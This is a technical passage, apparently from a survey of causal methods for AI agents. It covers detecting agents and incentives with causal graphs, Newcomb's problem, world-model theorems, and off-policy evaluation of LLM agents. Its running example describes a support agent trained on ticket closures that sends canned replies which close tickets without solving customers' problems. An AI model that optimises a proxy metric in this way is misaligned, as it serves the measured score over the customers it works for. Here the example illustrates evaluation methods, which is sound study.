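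Most agents trained by trial and error resemble the thermostat. Suppose customers stopped giving up after canned replies, so that these replies closed only 52% of tickets, against 80% for investigations. Retraining for closures would then produce an agent that investigates, but the agent already in service would keep sending canned replies because its policy no longer changes. The training process therefore passes the test, but the finished policy does not. An agent built on a language model would pass without retraining if it changed its replies after reading a notice about the customers' new habits.

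The test can also show what a system is optimising. Suppose an experimenter makes finding the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

Someone who doesn't know which score the developers use can run the same experiment to tell the closure diagram from the solution diagram. The experimenter first arranges for every ticket to stay closed whatever the agent does, then swaps the solution rates of the two actions and has the agent retrained. If training rewards solved problems, the policy switches from investigations to canned replies. If it rewards closures, the policy stays the same because no action affects the score any more.

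Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. It varies one variable or mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, and draws an arrow to whatever responds. The procedure classifies a variable as a decision if its policy responds to a mechanism only while the action has effects. It classifies a variable as a utility if the policy still responds to that variable's mechanism after the variable's own effects are removed.

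They prove that the procedure finds the correct graph under several assumptions:

- Agents act optimally after every change and always break ties in the same way.
- Experimenters can set each mechanism to any deterministic function.
- Apart from decisions, no variable has a mechanism that adapts for the sake of its consequences.
- Each agent's decisions can affect its own utility, and different agents have different utilities.

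If a person and a robot share a utility, for instance, the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

Mechanism nodes also reveal an incentive that the tests in the previous section can miss. The repaired recommender still gains from changing users' opinions if its click predictor learned from ordinary click records. A mechanised graph shows this incentive as a path from the way opinions respond to posts, through the rule for predicted clicks, to the policy. The ordinary diagram is the same with or without that path. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the incentive tests are reliable only when no mechanism other than a policy has incoming arrows.

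### When several agents act as one

Actor-critic systems are a common design for agents that learn from reward. One component, the critic, estimates the reward of each action, and another, the actor, picks the action with the highest estimate. If a modeller treats only the critic as the agent, the incentive to influence the state of the world disappears, as in Carey's Q-learning example, even though the whole system steers the world towards states with high reward.

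Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents here. They also offer a coarser graph in which a single agent chooses the action and receives the reward, and the incentive appears in that graph. But they don't explain when it is legitimate to merge two agents into one.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as a collective agent if a model that treats its joint actions as one rational, goal-directed choice successfully predicts its behaviour. They make this criterion exact using *causal abstraction*, which specifies when a simple causal model faithfully represents a detailed one. Their account justifies the coarse actor-critic graph, and they also use it to measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into one agent.

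The criterion needs a safeguard because anything perfectly optimises a utility that never varies. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

Some groups fail the criterion if "rational" means choosing the best response to everyone else's policy, but meet it under another definition. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the choice of definition may matter especially for AI agents that interact with copies of themselves or can read one another's parameters. The standard example of a conflict between definitions of rationality involves one agent and a predictor.

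### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised what is now called Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor that is right 99% of the time forecasts the choice. It puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone.

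The graph has these arrows:

- policy → action
- policy → prediction
- prediction → contents of the opaque box
- contents → payout
- action → payout

The action and the prediction are correlated because both depend on the policy. The graph has no arrow from the action to the prediction because the prediction came first. Three decision theories use this graph in different ways.

*Evidential decision theory* treats the action as evidence and calculates the expected payout given that the agent takes it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the expected payout of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected payout of taking both is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

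*Causal decision theory* treats the action as an intervention, which removes the arrow from the policy to the action. The opaque box then has the same probability *p* of being full whatever the agent does. Taking only that box has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

In *functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, the agent picks whichever output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting everything that procedure influences. In this graph, that amounts to intervening on the policy. The prediction changes with the policy, so the values are again $990,000 and $11,000.

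| Theory | Operation on the graph | One box | Both boxes | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Observe the action | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| Causal | Intervene on the action | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both boxes |
| Functional | Intervene on the policy | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

The 99% matters little. Evidential and functional decision theory recommend one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

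The best argument for evidential decision theory is that its followers leave with far more money on average, and that it needs only conditional probabilities, so they don't have to determine which causal links are real. Critics point to cases like the old support logs, where canned replies had a slightly higher success rate only because they went mostly to easy tickets. An evidential agent that couldn't see a ticket's difficulty and applied the logged rates to itself would send the canned reply, even though investigating works better. Defenders reply that an agent that knows how it is making its choice has no reason to treat itself as a random draw from the logs.

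Causal decision theory handles the logs correctly, and its argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is also simple. The money is already in place, so a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whether that box was full or empty. Causal theorists concede that people who take one box end up richer, but say that the predictor rewards a disposition, which the choice can no longer change.

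Functional decision theory gets the higher payout in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's decision procedure influences the forecast. It also avoids the mistake about the logs, where canned replies were linked to success through ticket difficulty, which a new agent's decision procedure doesn't influence. Its supporters add that even a causal theorist would commit to taking one box if allowed to choose a policy before the prediction. But there is no agreed method for working out what else would change if a decision procedure had a different output. The theory also has uncomfortable consequences, such as recommending that the agent leave the $1,000 even when both boxes are transparent and full.

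A modeller predicting a real agent needs to know which node to intervene on. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents optimise each decision while the other mechanisms stay fixed, so no agent exploits the effect of its policy on another agent's policy. They describe a pair of agents in which one agent's decision doesn't affect its own utility, but its policy does, because the other agent responds to that policy. Their procedure fails to recognise the first agent's choice as a decision. They leave open which agents learn to use their policies to influence others. An agent trained with rewards over many rounds of Newcomb's problem might well learn to take one box, whereas a graph with the intervention on the action would predict that it takes both.

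### Agents that adapt to every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes in conditions must have learned a correct causal graph.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and on the environment, but the decision doesn't influence the parts of the environment that affect utility. Forecasting tasks fit this description, but the support agent's replies don't, since they help determine whether the problem goes away. The best decision must also depend on the probabilities in the environment, because otherwise an agent could do well without knowing anything about them.

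The changes are *local interventions*. Each replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone. Examples are fixing the variable at a constant, adding a set amount to it, or swapping yes and no. The set also includes every mixture of local interventions, in which each happens with a certain probability. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no training under it.

Performance is measured by *regret*, the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy:

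δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

If regret is zero under every mixture, the agent's policies determine the whole causal graph of the variables upstream of utility, together with their probabilities. If regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate version that may lack some weak arrows. When δ is small, the error in each conditional probability grows in proportion to δ.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose a forecasting program at the support desk bets on whether an investigation will solve a hard ticket, and earns 1 for a correct bet. Since 60% of these tickets are solved, it bets on success. An experimenter then announces that a fraction *q* of tickets will be made unsolvable. The chance of success falls to 0.6 × (1 − *q*), and an optimal program changes its bet when this drops below one half, at *q* = 1/6. An observer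 who sees only the bets can calculate the original success rate from the switching point, as 0.5 / (1 − 1/6) = 0.6.

If the experimenter makes all tickets easy and repeats the test, the switch comes at *q* = 4/9, which gives a success rate of 90%. The difference between 60% and 90% shows that difficulty affects success. Richens and Everitt show that enough tests of this kind recover the full graph, including relations between variables that the agent never observes. They also tried this method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

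The theorem covers "almost all" environments because it fails in a few finely balanced ones. If one variable changes the spread of another but not its average, and utility depends on the average, no decision will reveal the first variable. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. An accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for any such change, and small errors in the model cause proportionately small regret.

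Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms. Under the theorem, the same requirement applies to a medical AI, but few real systems encounter local interventions on every relevant variable, let alone handle them all well. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would reveal a less complete model. They also expect the result to extend to agents whose decisions affect the environment, which their proof does not cover.

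### Goals of growing depth

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that do act on their environment. It keeps the environment the same and varies the goal instead.

The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change. A table of these probabilities is a *transition model*.

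A simple goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be chained into a longer goal, whose *depth* is the number of simple goals in the chain. Goals can also be combined as alternatives, so a maintenance robot might have the goal of either completing a fixed sequence of repairs or finding an engineer and raising the alarm. An agent counts as competent to depth *n* with failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

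Such an agent's policy reveals the transition model, because its choice between two alternatives shows which one is more likely to succeed. For example, suppose an agent can pursue either of two goals: that at most *k* of its next 100 investigations of hard tickets succeed, or that more than *k* do. Its first action shows which goal it is pursuing. Since the success rate is 60%, a competent agent chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is well below 60 and "at most *k*" when *k* is well above it. The value of *k* at which the agent switches gives an estimate of the success rate. The algorithm of Richens and colleagues presents a series of choices like this one and needs only the agent's answers.

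For a transition with true probability *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a transition happens half the time, and an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. If it does so for goals up to depth 101, the estimate of the transition's probability is within 10 percentage points of the true value. At depth 10,001, it is within one. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. For agents close to optimal, the error shrinks faster, in line with δ/√*n* plus 1/*n*. Estimates for rare transitions can still be poor in relative terms, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than the probability itself.

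Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on increasingly long records of random behaviour, which let the agents handle deeper goals. Every agent still failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. But the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which the average failure rate stayed within 4%. The theorem's conditions may therefore be stricter than necessary, although a test in such a small environment is weak evidence of how the method would work in a large one.

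The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the state right after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without having learned the transition probabilities, and that observers can't derive useful bounds on those probabilities from its policy. The support agent is short-sighted because it gives each ticket a single reply. If it sends everyone the canned reply, an observer can infer that this reply scores higher, but not that it closes 94% of tickets.

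The theorem establishes that the agent's policy contains the information in a causal model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

### A transition model is not a causal graph

A transition model contains some causal information because it covers the effects of the agent's own actions, but it doesn't show which of two simultaneous variables influences the other. Suppose the support company records every evening whether the queue is long and whether customers are angry. After a typical day's work by the agent, both are true 40% of the time, neither is true 40% of the time, and each is true alone 10% of the time. The agent can use these figures to plan for any goal that concerns queues and anger, without knowing whether either one influences the other.

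Now the company hires temporary staff who clear the queue every evening. If long queues make customers angry, the share of evenings with angry customers falls from 50% to 20%, but if angry customers lengthen the queue by writing repeatedly, the share stays at 50%. The old transition model fits both explanations equally well.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent could excel at every task its developers set and still have no basis for predicting what the temporary staff will change.

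### What behaviour leaves open

An observer who wants to predict such an agent faces the same difficulty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed. The observer knows these effects but can't see the model.

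Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, and 40% of patients are naturally at level 1. Among these, treatment A works for half and treatment B for all. The developers then consider using the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on everything observed so far and disagree about these patients:

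| Success rate with blood pressure fixed at level 1 | Treatment A | Treatment B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The models differ only in what they predict for the 60% of patients who would not naturally be at level 1. Nobody has seen how these patients respond to either treatment at that level. Two AIs, one using each model, would therefore behave identically during the observation period and then make opposite choices.

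Past behaviour still gives some information. Treatment B works for all of the 40% whose response is known, so in the new setting its success rate must be between 40% and 100%. Treatment A works for half of them, so its rate is between 20% and 80%. The advantage of B over A is therefore between −40 and +80 percentage points. This range is narrower than the −100 to +100 possible without data, but it includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

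The general rule compares the worst case for one decision with the best case for another. If the agent observes nothing before it decides and the change fixes some variables at values *z*, an observer can rule out decision *d\** exactly when some other decision *d* satisfies

P_d(*z*) E_d[*Y* | *z*] > P_d\*(*z*) E_d\*[*Y* | *z*] + 1 − P_d\*(*z*)

Here *Y* is utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and the subscripts show which decision the agent took. The left side is calculated as if *d* failed in every unobserved case, and the right side as if *d\** succeeded in all of them. The more common *z* was during observation, the easier the condition is to meet. In the medical example, the observer could rule out treatment A if more than two thirds of patients had naturally been at level 1.

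Observations from several environments tighten the bounds. But if the observer and the agent know only that some mechanism will change, not how, past behaviour doesn't rule anything out. Partial knowledge of the new conditions helps a little. For example, if 90% of the new patients are known to be at level 1, but nobody knows why, B's disadvantage among patients at that level is at most 55 points, though A's could be as much as 100.

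The bounds also widen if the agent is pursuing a substitute for the recorded outcome. Suppose the agent's own measure of success is good in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded outcome is good. B's greatest possible disadvantage by the agent's measure then grows from 40 to 64 points. If there is no known link between the two measures, it grows to 100.

An observer cannot determine some of the agent's beliefs, however much data they collect in the original environment. For example, they cannot tell whether the agent's own model implies that its decisions are counterfactually fair, because every pattern of behaviour is compatible with both a fair model and a very unfair one.

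### Which assumptions reconcile the results

The theorems on world models seem to show that behaviour reveals what an agent has learned, while the medical example seems to show that it doesn't. The theorems and the example make different assumptions about the agent's competence and how much of its behaviour the observer sees.

| Result | Assumed competence | Observed behaviour | What an observer can recover |
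|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Low regret after every local intervention | Decisions under all those interventions | An approximate causal graph with its probabilities |
| Richens and colleagues | Success at many deep goals in one environment | Actions for those goals | A transition model |
| Bellot and colleagues | Correct beliefs about its decisions' effects in the observed environment | Decisions and results in that environment | A range for how much better one decision is than another |

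Suppose the first model of the medical example is true and the AI has the second. It will give treatment A to patients on the second drug, which works for 20% of them, when treatment B would work for 80%, a regret of 0.6. Richens and Everitt assume that the AI has low regret after every local intervention, which rules out the second model. Bellot and colleagues assume nothing about how well the AI performs when patients take the second drug, so both models remain possible.

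An observer can't predict what the AI will do from its low regret alone. If the observer knows that the AI copes well with the drug, but not which treatment works better with it, they can't predict the AI's choice. Richens and Everitt avoid this problem by assuming access to the AI's decisions under every intervention, including the one in question.

The algorithm for recovering transition models can be adapted to agents with mistaken beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is close to optimal according to its own model, rather than in the real environment, the same questions recover that model with the same bound on the error. This result is more useful for prediction, because an agent acts on its mistaken beliefs too. But the recovered model is still a transition model, so the agent's response to the temporary staff who clear the queue would remain uncertain.

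Developers who expect a particular change therefore learn most by including it in their tests. At the support desk, they could simulate customers who reopen unsolved tickets, tell the agent about them, and record whether it starts to investigate. They could not learn this from the agent's canned replies to current customers, however many they observed.

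## Estimating how another policy would have done

Developers who want to replace the support agent could run the new one on real tickets and count how many problems it solves. That takes time, and customers get worse support if the new agent is worse. *Off-policy evaluation* instead estimates the performance of one policy, the *target policy*, from the logs of another, the *behaviour policy*. In the main example below, the target policy always sends the canned reply, and the logs cover the 1,000 tickets the old agent handled.

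### What the logs must contain

The estimate is trustworthy if four requirements hold:

1. The logs record each action and what the agent observed before choosing it.
2. No hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.
3. There is overlap, so the behaviour policy sometimes took every action that the target policy would take in the same situation.
4. The logged outcome is the intended outcome.

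Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that "off-policy" means only that the two policies differ, which doesn't guarantee that an estimate has a causal meaning. For that, the logged outcome must also be the one that the recorded action produces. This would fail if "canned reply" in the logs covered several texts and the new agent used only the worst of them. In a run with many steps, the second requirement must hold at each step, given everything recorded up to then.

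Software agents can meet the second requirement by design. If the logs contain the agent's complete input, only that input and random sampling can have influenced its choice. The requirement is less likely to hold when people made the logged decisions, because they may have used information that the logs don't include.

Knowledge missing from the data can make an action look worse or better than it is. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense a severe condition, so patients who receive it do badly even if it helps them. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) describes an expert who walks through a corridor beside lava only when the wind is favourable. The logs record the steps but not the wind,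 so walking forward looks perfectly safe.

### Adjusting and reweighting the support logs

If the logs do record the common cause, an analyst can adjust for it. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues give the general formula, in which *u* is the common cause:

E[outcome | do(action)] = Σ_u E[outcome | action, u] P(u)

At the support desk, *u* is difficulty, and this calculation corrected the raw figures from 64% to 40% for canned replies and from 63% to 75% for investigations.

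*Importance weighting* gives the same result without estimating a separate success rate for each kind of ticket. It weights each logged case by the probability of its action under the target policy divided by the probability under the behaviour policy, so actions that the old agent rarely took count for more.

| Logged tickets | Number | Solved | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
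| Easy, canned reply | 450 | 315 | 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 500 | 350 |
| Hard, canned reply | 50 | 5 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 500 | 50 |
| All investigated | 500 | 315 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted logs contain 400 solved tickets out of 1,000, or 40%. But half of that estimate rests on 50 hard tickets, and one more or one fewer success among them moves it by a full percentage point. The *effective sample size* expresses this loss of information:

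ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (450 × 1.11² + 50 × 10²), which equals 180 when the 1.11 is left unrounded. The 1,000 logged tickets are about as useful for judging the always-canned policy as 180 tickets handled by that policy. This figure is approximate because the formula uses only the weights, not the outcomes.

The same weights can also be used to estimate the closure rate. In the logs, 97% of easy tickets and 91% of hard ones stayed closed after a canned reply. Weighting gives (485 + 455) / 1,000 = 94%, which is exactly what the always-canned agent would achieve. But closure is the wrong outcome to measure. An analyst who compared this 94% with the 80% closure rate for always investigating would recommend the always-canned agent, which solves 35 percentage points fewer problems. The effective sample size would not reveal this problem, since it is 180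 for both outcomes.

### Four estimators

Let *x* be the observed situation, *a* the action and *r* the outcome. Let π be the target policy, μ the behaviour policy, and *w* = π(*a*|*x*) / μ(*a*|*x*) the weight. An *outcome model* q̂(*x*, *a*) predicts the average outcome of an action in a situation, and *m*(*x*) = Σₐ π(*a*|*x*) q̂(*x*, *a*) is its prediction for the target policy. With *n* logged cases, the usual estimators are:

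- importance weighting: (1/*n*) Σ *wᵢ rᵢ*
- self-normalised importance weighting: Σ *wᵢ rᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*
- outcome model: (1/*n*) Σ *m*(*xᵢ*)
- doubly robust: (1/*n*) Σ [*m*(*xᵢ*) + *wᵢ* (*rᵢ* − q̂(*xᵢ*, *aᵢ*))]

The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's prediction and corrects it by the weighted average of the model's errors on the logged cases. Suppose an analyst leaves out difficulty when fitting the outcome model, which then predicts 64% for every canned reply. On the weighted logs, these predictions are 24 points too high on average. Subtracting 24 from 64 gives the correct 40%.

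Now suppose the outcome model is right, but the analyst wrongly believes that the old agent chose its actions by coin flip. The weights are then wrong, but the outcome model's errors average zero among easy tickets and among hard ones, so the weighted errors also average zero and the estimate is still right on average. If the outcome model and the weights both ignore difficulty, the estimate can be biased.

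| Estimated solution rate, always canned | Both inputs right | Outcome model wrong | Behaviour probabilities wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 40% | 40% | 64% | 64% |
| Outcome model | 40% | 64% | 40% | 64% |
| Doubly robust | 40% | 40% | 40% | 64% |

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, derive a general formula for the bias of the doubly robust estimator. The bias is the average of Δ × δ, where Δ is the outcome model's error for the target policy's action and δ = 1 − μ/μ̂. Here μ is the true probability of that action under the behaviour policy, and μ̂ is its estimate. The bias is zero if either error is zero everywhere, and it is small if both errors are small. For example, if the predictions are 10 points off and δ is 0.1, the bias is one point.

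The result requires that the analyst fit both inputs on data other than the cases being averaged. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) adds that the target policy must not depend on those cases either, and suggests splitting the logs. Otherwise, if a developer tries 50 policies on the same logs and reports the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. If nobody recorded the old agent's probabilities, the analyst has to estimate them. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) proves that one estimator that does this still approaches the right answer as the logs grow, if at least one of the two models has the correct form.

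Correcting the outcome model can also give a more precise estimate than weighting alone. The table shows the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) for 1,000 support tickets when all inputs are right.

| Standard error, in percentage points | Always canned | Always investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Self-normalised importance weighting | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Doubly robust | 2.6 | 2.5 |
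| Running the policy on 1,000 new tickets | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Plain importance weighting does badly for investigations because the old agent rarely investigated easy tickets. Each one it solved by investigating counts ten times, so the estimate swings with how many of them happen to be in the logs. Self-normalising removes most of this effect by dividing by the total weight. The doubly robust estimator removes it by weighting only the prediction errors, which are smaller than the outcomes.

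Dudík and colleagues tested their doubly robust estimator on nine public classification datasets. They turned each dataset into a set of logs by choosing one possible answer at random for each case and revealing only whether that answer was right. The doubly robust estimator and importance weighting were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimator had the smaller overall error. A simple outcome model alone was heavily biased. The experimenters knew the exact probability of choosing each answer, so these tests show that the estimator protects against a wrong outcome model, but not whether it protects against wrong probabilities.

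### Weights multiply over a run

When a run has many steps, its weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

*w* = Π_t π(*a_t*|*h_t*) / μ(*a_t*|*h_t*)

Here *h_t* is everything the agent has observed and done before choosing action *a_t*. The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel out because they are the same for both policies.

A ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. This would happen if the old agent chose between two actions by coin flip and the new agent always takes a particular one. Only about one logged run in a million would match the new agent throughout, and every other run would have a weight of zero. A log of 1,000 runs would probably contain no match. Plain importance weighting would then return zero, and the self-normalised form would divide zero by zero.

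Shorter runs suffer as well. If a run consisted of three independent support tickets, the effective sample size would shrink by a factor of 0.18 three times over. A thousand logged runs would be worth about six. (In the simulated sepsis experiment described in the next section, importance weighting was misleading too.)

For a language model, even a single reply is a long run, because the model writes it one *token*, or piece of a word, at a time. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether logged replies could still be used to rank models. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and five policies, including a clone of the logged policy and a deliberately unhelpful one. The reference scores came from GPT-5, not from people. They measured how often a method put two policies in the right order, which guessing would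 do half the time.

Self-normalised importance weighting gave the right ranking 38% of the time. A method that evened out the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the logs to over 80%, but it still gave the right ranking only 47% of the time. Even the clone, whose weights should all equal 1, had an effective sample size of only 26% of the logs before the weights were evened out, because the recomputed token probabilities were unreliable.

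A large effective sample size shows only that the estimate doesn't depend mostly on a few cases. If an analyst gave every support ticket a weight of 1, the effective sample size would be 1,000, the maximum possible, but the estimate for the always-canned policy would just be the old agent's solution rate, 63.5%.

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure by poor coverage. They define a region that contains a share α of the target policy's replies and a share β of the logged ones, and prove a lower limit on the standard error of importance weighting:

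standard error ≥ σα / √(β*n*) × √(1 + χ²)

In this formula, σ is the smallest random variation in outcomes within the region, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their replies inside it. A region that held 90% of the target policy's typical replies held only 19% to 49% of logged replies when the policies differed meaningfully. That shortage alone would raise the limit by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. Landesberg and Narayan report overall factors of 24 to 61, so most of the problem seems to come from the mismatch inside the region.

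The paper instead recommends having the target policy write new replies to the old prompts. A cheap model judge scores these replies, and the analyst corrects the scores using a small sample with reference labels. This method ranked 94% of pairs correctly, and a doubly robust estimator that added the logged replies did no better. The method assumes that the correction also holds for the new policy. A judge's errors can change with the style of the replies, so each new policy needs its own small check. In the experiment, the correction failed this check for the unhelpful policy.

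### Simulating the environment

A new agent is easy to test if a judge only has to read its replies. But an agent that issues refunds or edits files also needs an environment that responds to its actions, and the logs only show how the environment responded to the old agent. One solution is to train a *world model*, a program that learns from the logs how the environment responds, and run the new agent inside it.

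In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) simulate a new agent's runs with a diffusion model. The model starts with random noise and refines it in steps into a numerical summary of the next observation, refining all parts of the summary together. An adapter converts the summary into a form the agent can read, the agent chooses an action, and the model generates the next observation. Other components predict the reward and when the task ends. The estimate is the average total reward over many simulated runs. The new agent's action probabilities also guide the simulation towards futures that fit its behaviour.

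The experiments covered four sets of text-based tasks: answering questions from several documents, simulated science experiments, household chores and online shopping. Liu and colleagues made weaker versions of publicly available agents by replacing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of their actions with random ones. They ran every version in the real environment to get the true ranking, then measured how well each method reproduced it using rank correlation, where +1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

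| Method | Mean rank correlation, six comparisons | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion world model | +0.82 | +0.67 |
| Self-normalised importance weighting | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Outcome model fitted step by step | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| Simple outcome model | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance weighting | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The weights in these tasks spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, which explains why the methods that use them did poorly. Self-normalised weighting scored high in some comparisons, which Liu and colleagues attribute to ties created when tiny numbers were rounded to zero.

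The averages make the world model's lead look more certain than it is. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions, and for one of the household agents the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to +1.00. Most versions also differed in how randomly they acted, which is probably easier to detect than a difference between two competent agents. Rank correlation doesn't measure errors in the estimated rewards, so a developer couldn't use these results to decide whether an agent meets a required success rate.

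One theoretical claim in the paper also appears to be wrong. Liu and colleagues say that with a perfect model of the logs and guidance at full strength, the simulated runs follow the new agent's true distribution. But their formula multiplies the probability of each logged run by the new agent's action probabilities without dividing by the old agent's. If the old agent split its choices 90 to 10 between two actions and the new one splits them evenly, the formula still gives 90 to 10 instead of 50 to 50. The guidance is better understood as a heuristic, though it did help in the experiments. Removing it lowered the correlation on the shopping tasks from +0.90 to +0.30 in a test with a single random seed.

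### Evaluation without likelihoods

Importance weighting needs to know how likely each model was to write each reply, and companies that sell access to their models often don't disclose this. Human labels may also exist only for an older model's replies. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, address both problems for single replies:

1. Several small language models judge all the replies, old and new, and the method combines their verdicts into one score per reply.
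2. For each old reply, the human label minus the judges' score gives the judges' error.
3. Another model converts each reply and its prompt into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
4. The method weights the old replies so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new ones. *Optimal transport* measures this closeness as the least total distance needed to move one group onto the other.
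5. The estimate is the average score of the new replies plus the weighted average of the errors.

The last step resembles the doubly robust estimator, but it weights errors by similarity in meaning instead of the ratio of probabilities. A simpler method, *prediction-powered inference*, weights all errors equally. If the judges overrate the old model by 5 points and the new one by 20, this method's estimate for the new model is still 15 points too high.

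Xiang and colleagues estimated how often human raters would prefer a model's reply to one from a group of competitors. They used two collections of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. The table gives the average error, over ten repetitions, of the estimates that used a weighted combination of the small judges.

| Average error, in percentage points | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans, mixed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
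|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 26.3 | 27.3 | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust | 12.9 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Optimal transport | 7.1 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| One large judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.4 | 15.9 | 15.3 | 22.8 |

Optimal transport had the smallest error in every column. But on the two RewardBench 2 targets, its error had standard deviations of 4.6 and 7.7 points across repetitions, larger than its lead over the next-best method. Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator were also at a disadvantage, because they relied on a classifier's estimates of the missing probability ratios.

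The method still requires replies to overlap in meaning, though not in exact wording. It also assumes that the judges make similar errors on similar replies. When replies differ in many independent ways, adding labels improves the guaranteed accuracy slowly. With ten independent ways, halving the error bound can take about 1,000 times as many labels, which is one reason Xiang and colleagues compress the lists of numbers first. They leave conversations and other multi-step tasks to future work.

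### What remains possible when a requirement fails

If the logs record only whether tickets were closed, reweighting can't estimate how many problems were solved, so the company has to audit some of the logged tickets. To evaluate the always-canned policy, it needs to check only tickets that received a canned reply, since the others have a weight of zero.

A lack of overlap is easier to miss, because the formulas may still return a number. Suppose the old agent had never sent a canned reply to a hard ticket. Importance weighting would then give 35%, as if the canned reply always failed on hard tickets, and the self-normalised form would give 70%, as if hard tickets didn't exist. From the logs, the analyst can conclude only that the total lies between 35% and 85%, because the canned reply solves 70% of the easy half and anywhere from none to all of the hard half. The analyst could instead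 evaluate a policy that the logs cover, such as canned replies for easy tickets and investigations for hard ones, which solves 65%.

An evaluator can also bound a policy's success rate when a common cause is hidden. If the company hadn't recorded difficulty, it would know that canned replies solved 320 of the 500 tickets that received them, but not how many of the other 500 they would have solved. Always sending canned replies would therefore solve between 32% and 82% of all tickets. By the same reasoning, always investigating would solve between 31.5% and 81.5%. Each range contains the policy's true success rate, but the ranges overlap too much to show which policy is better.

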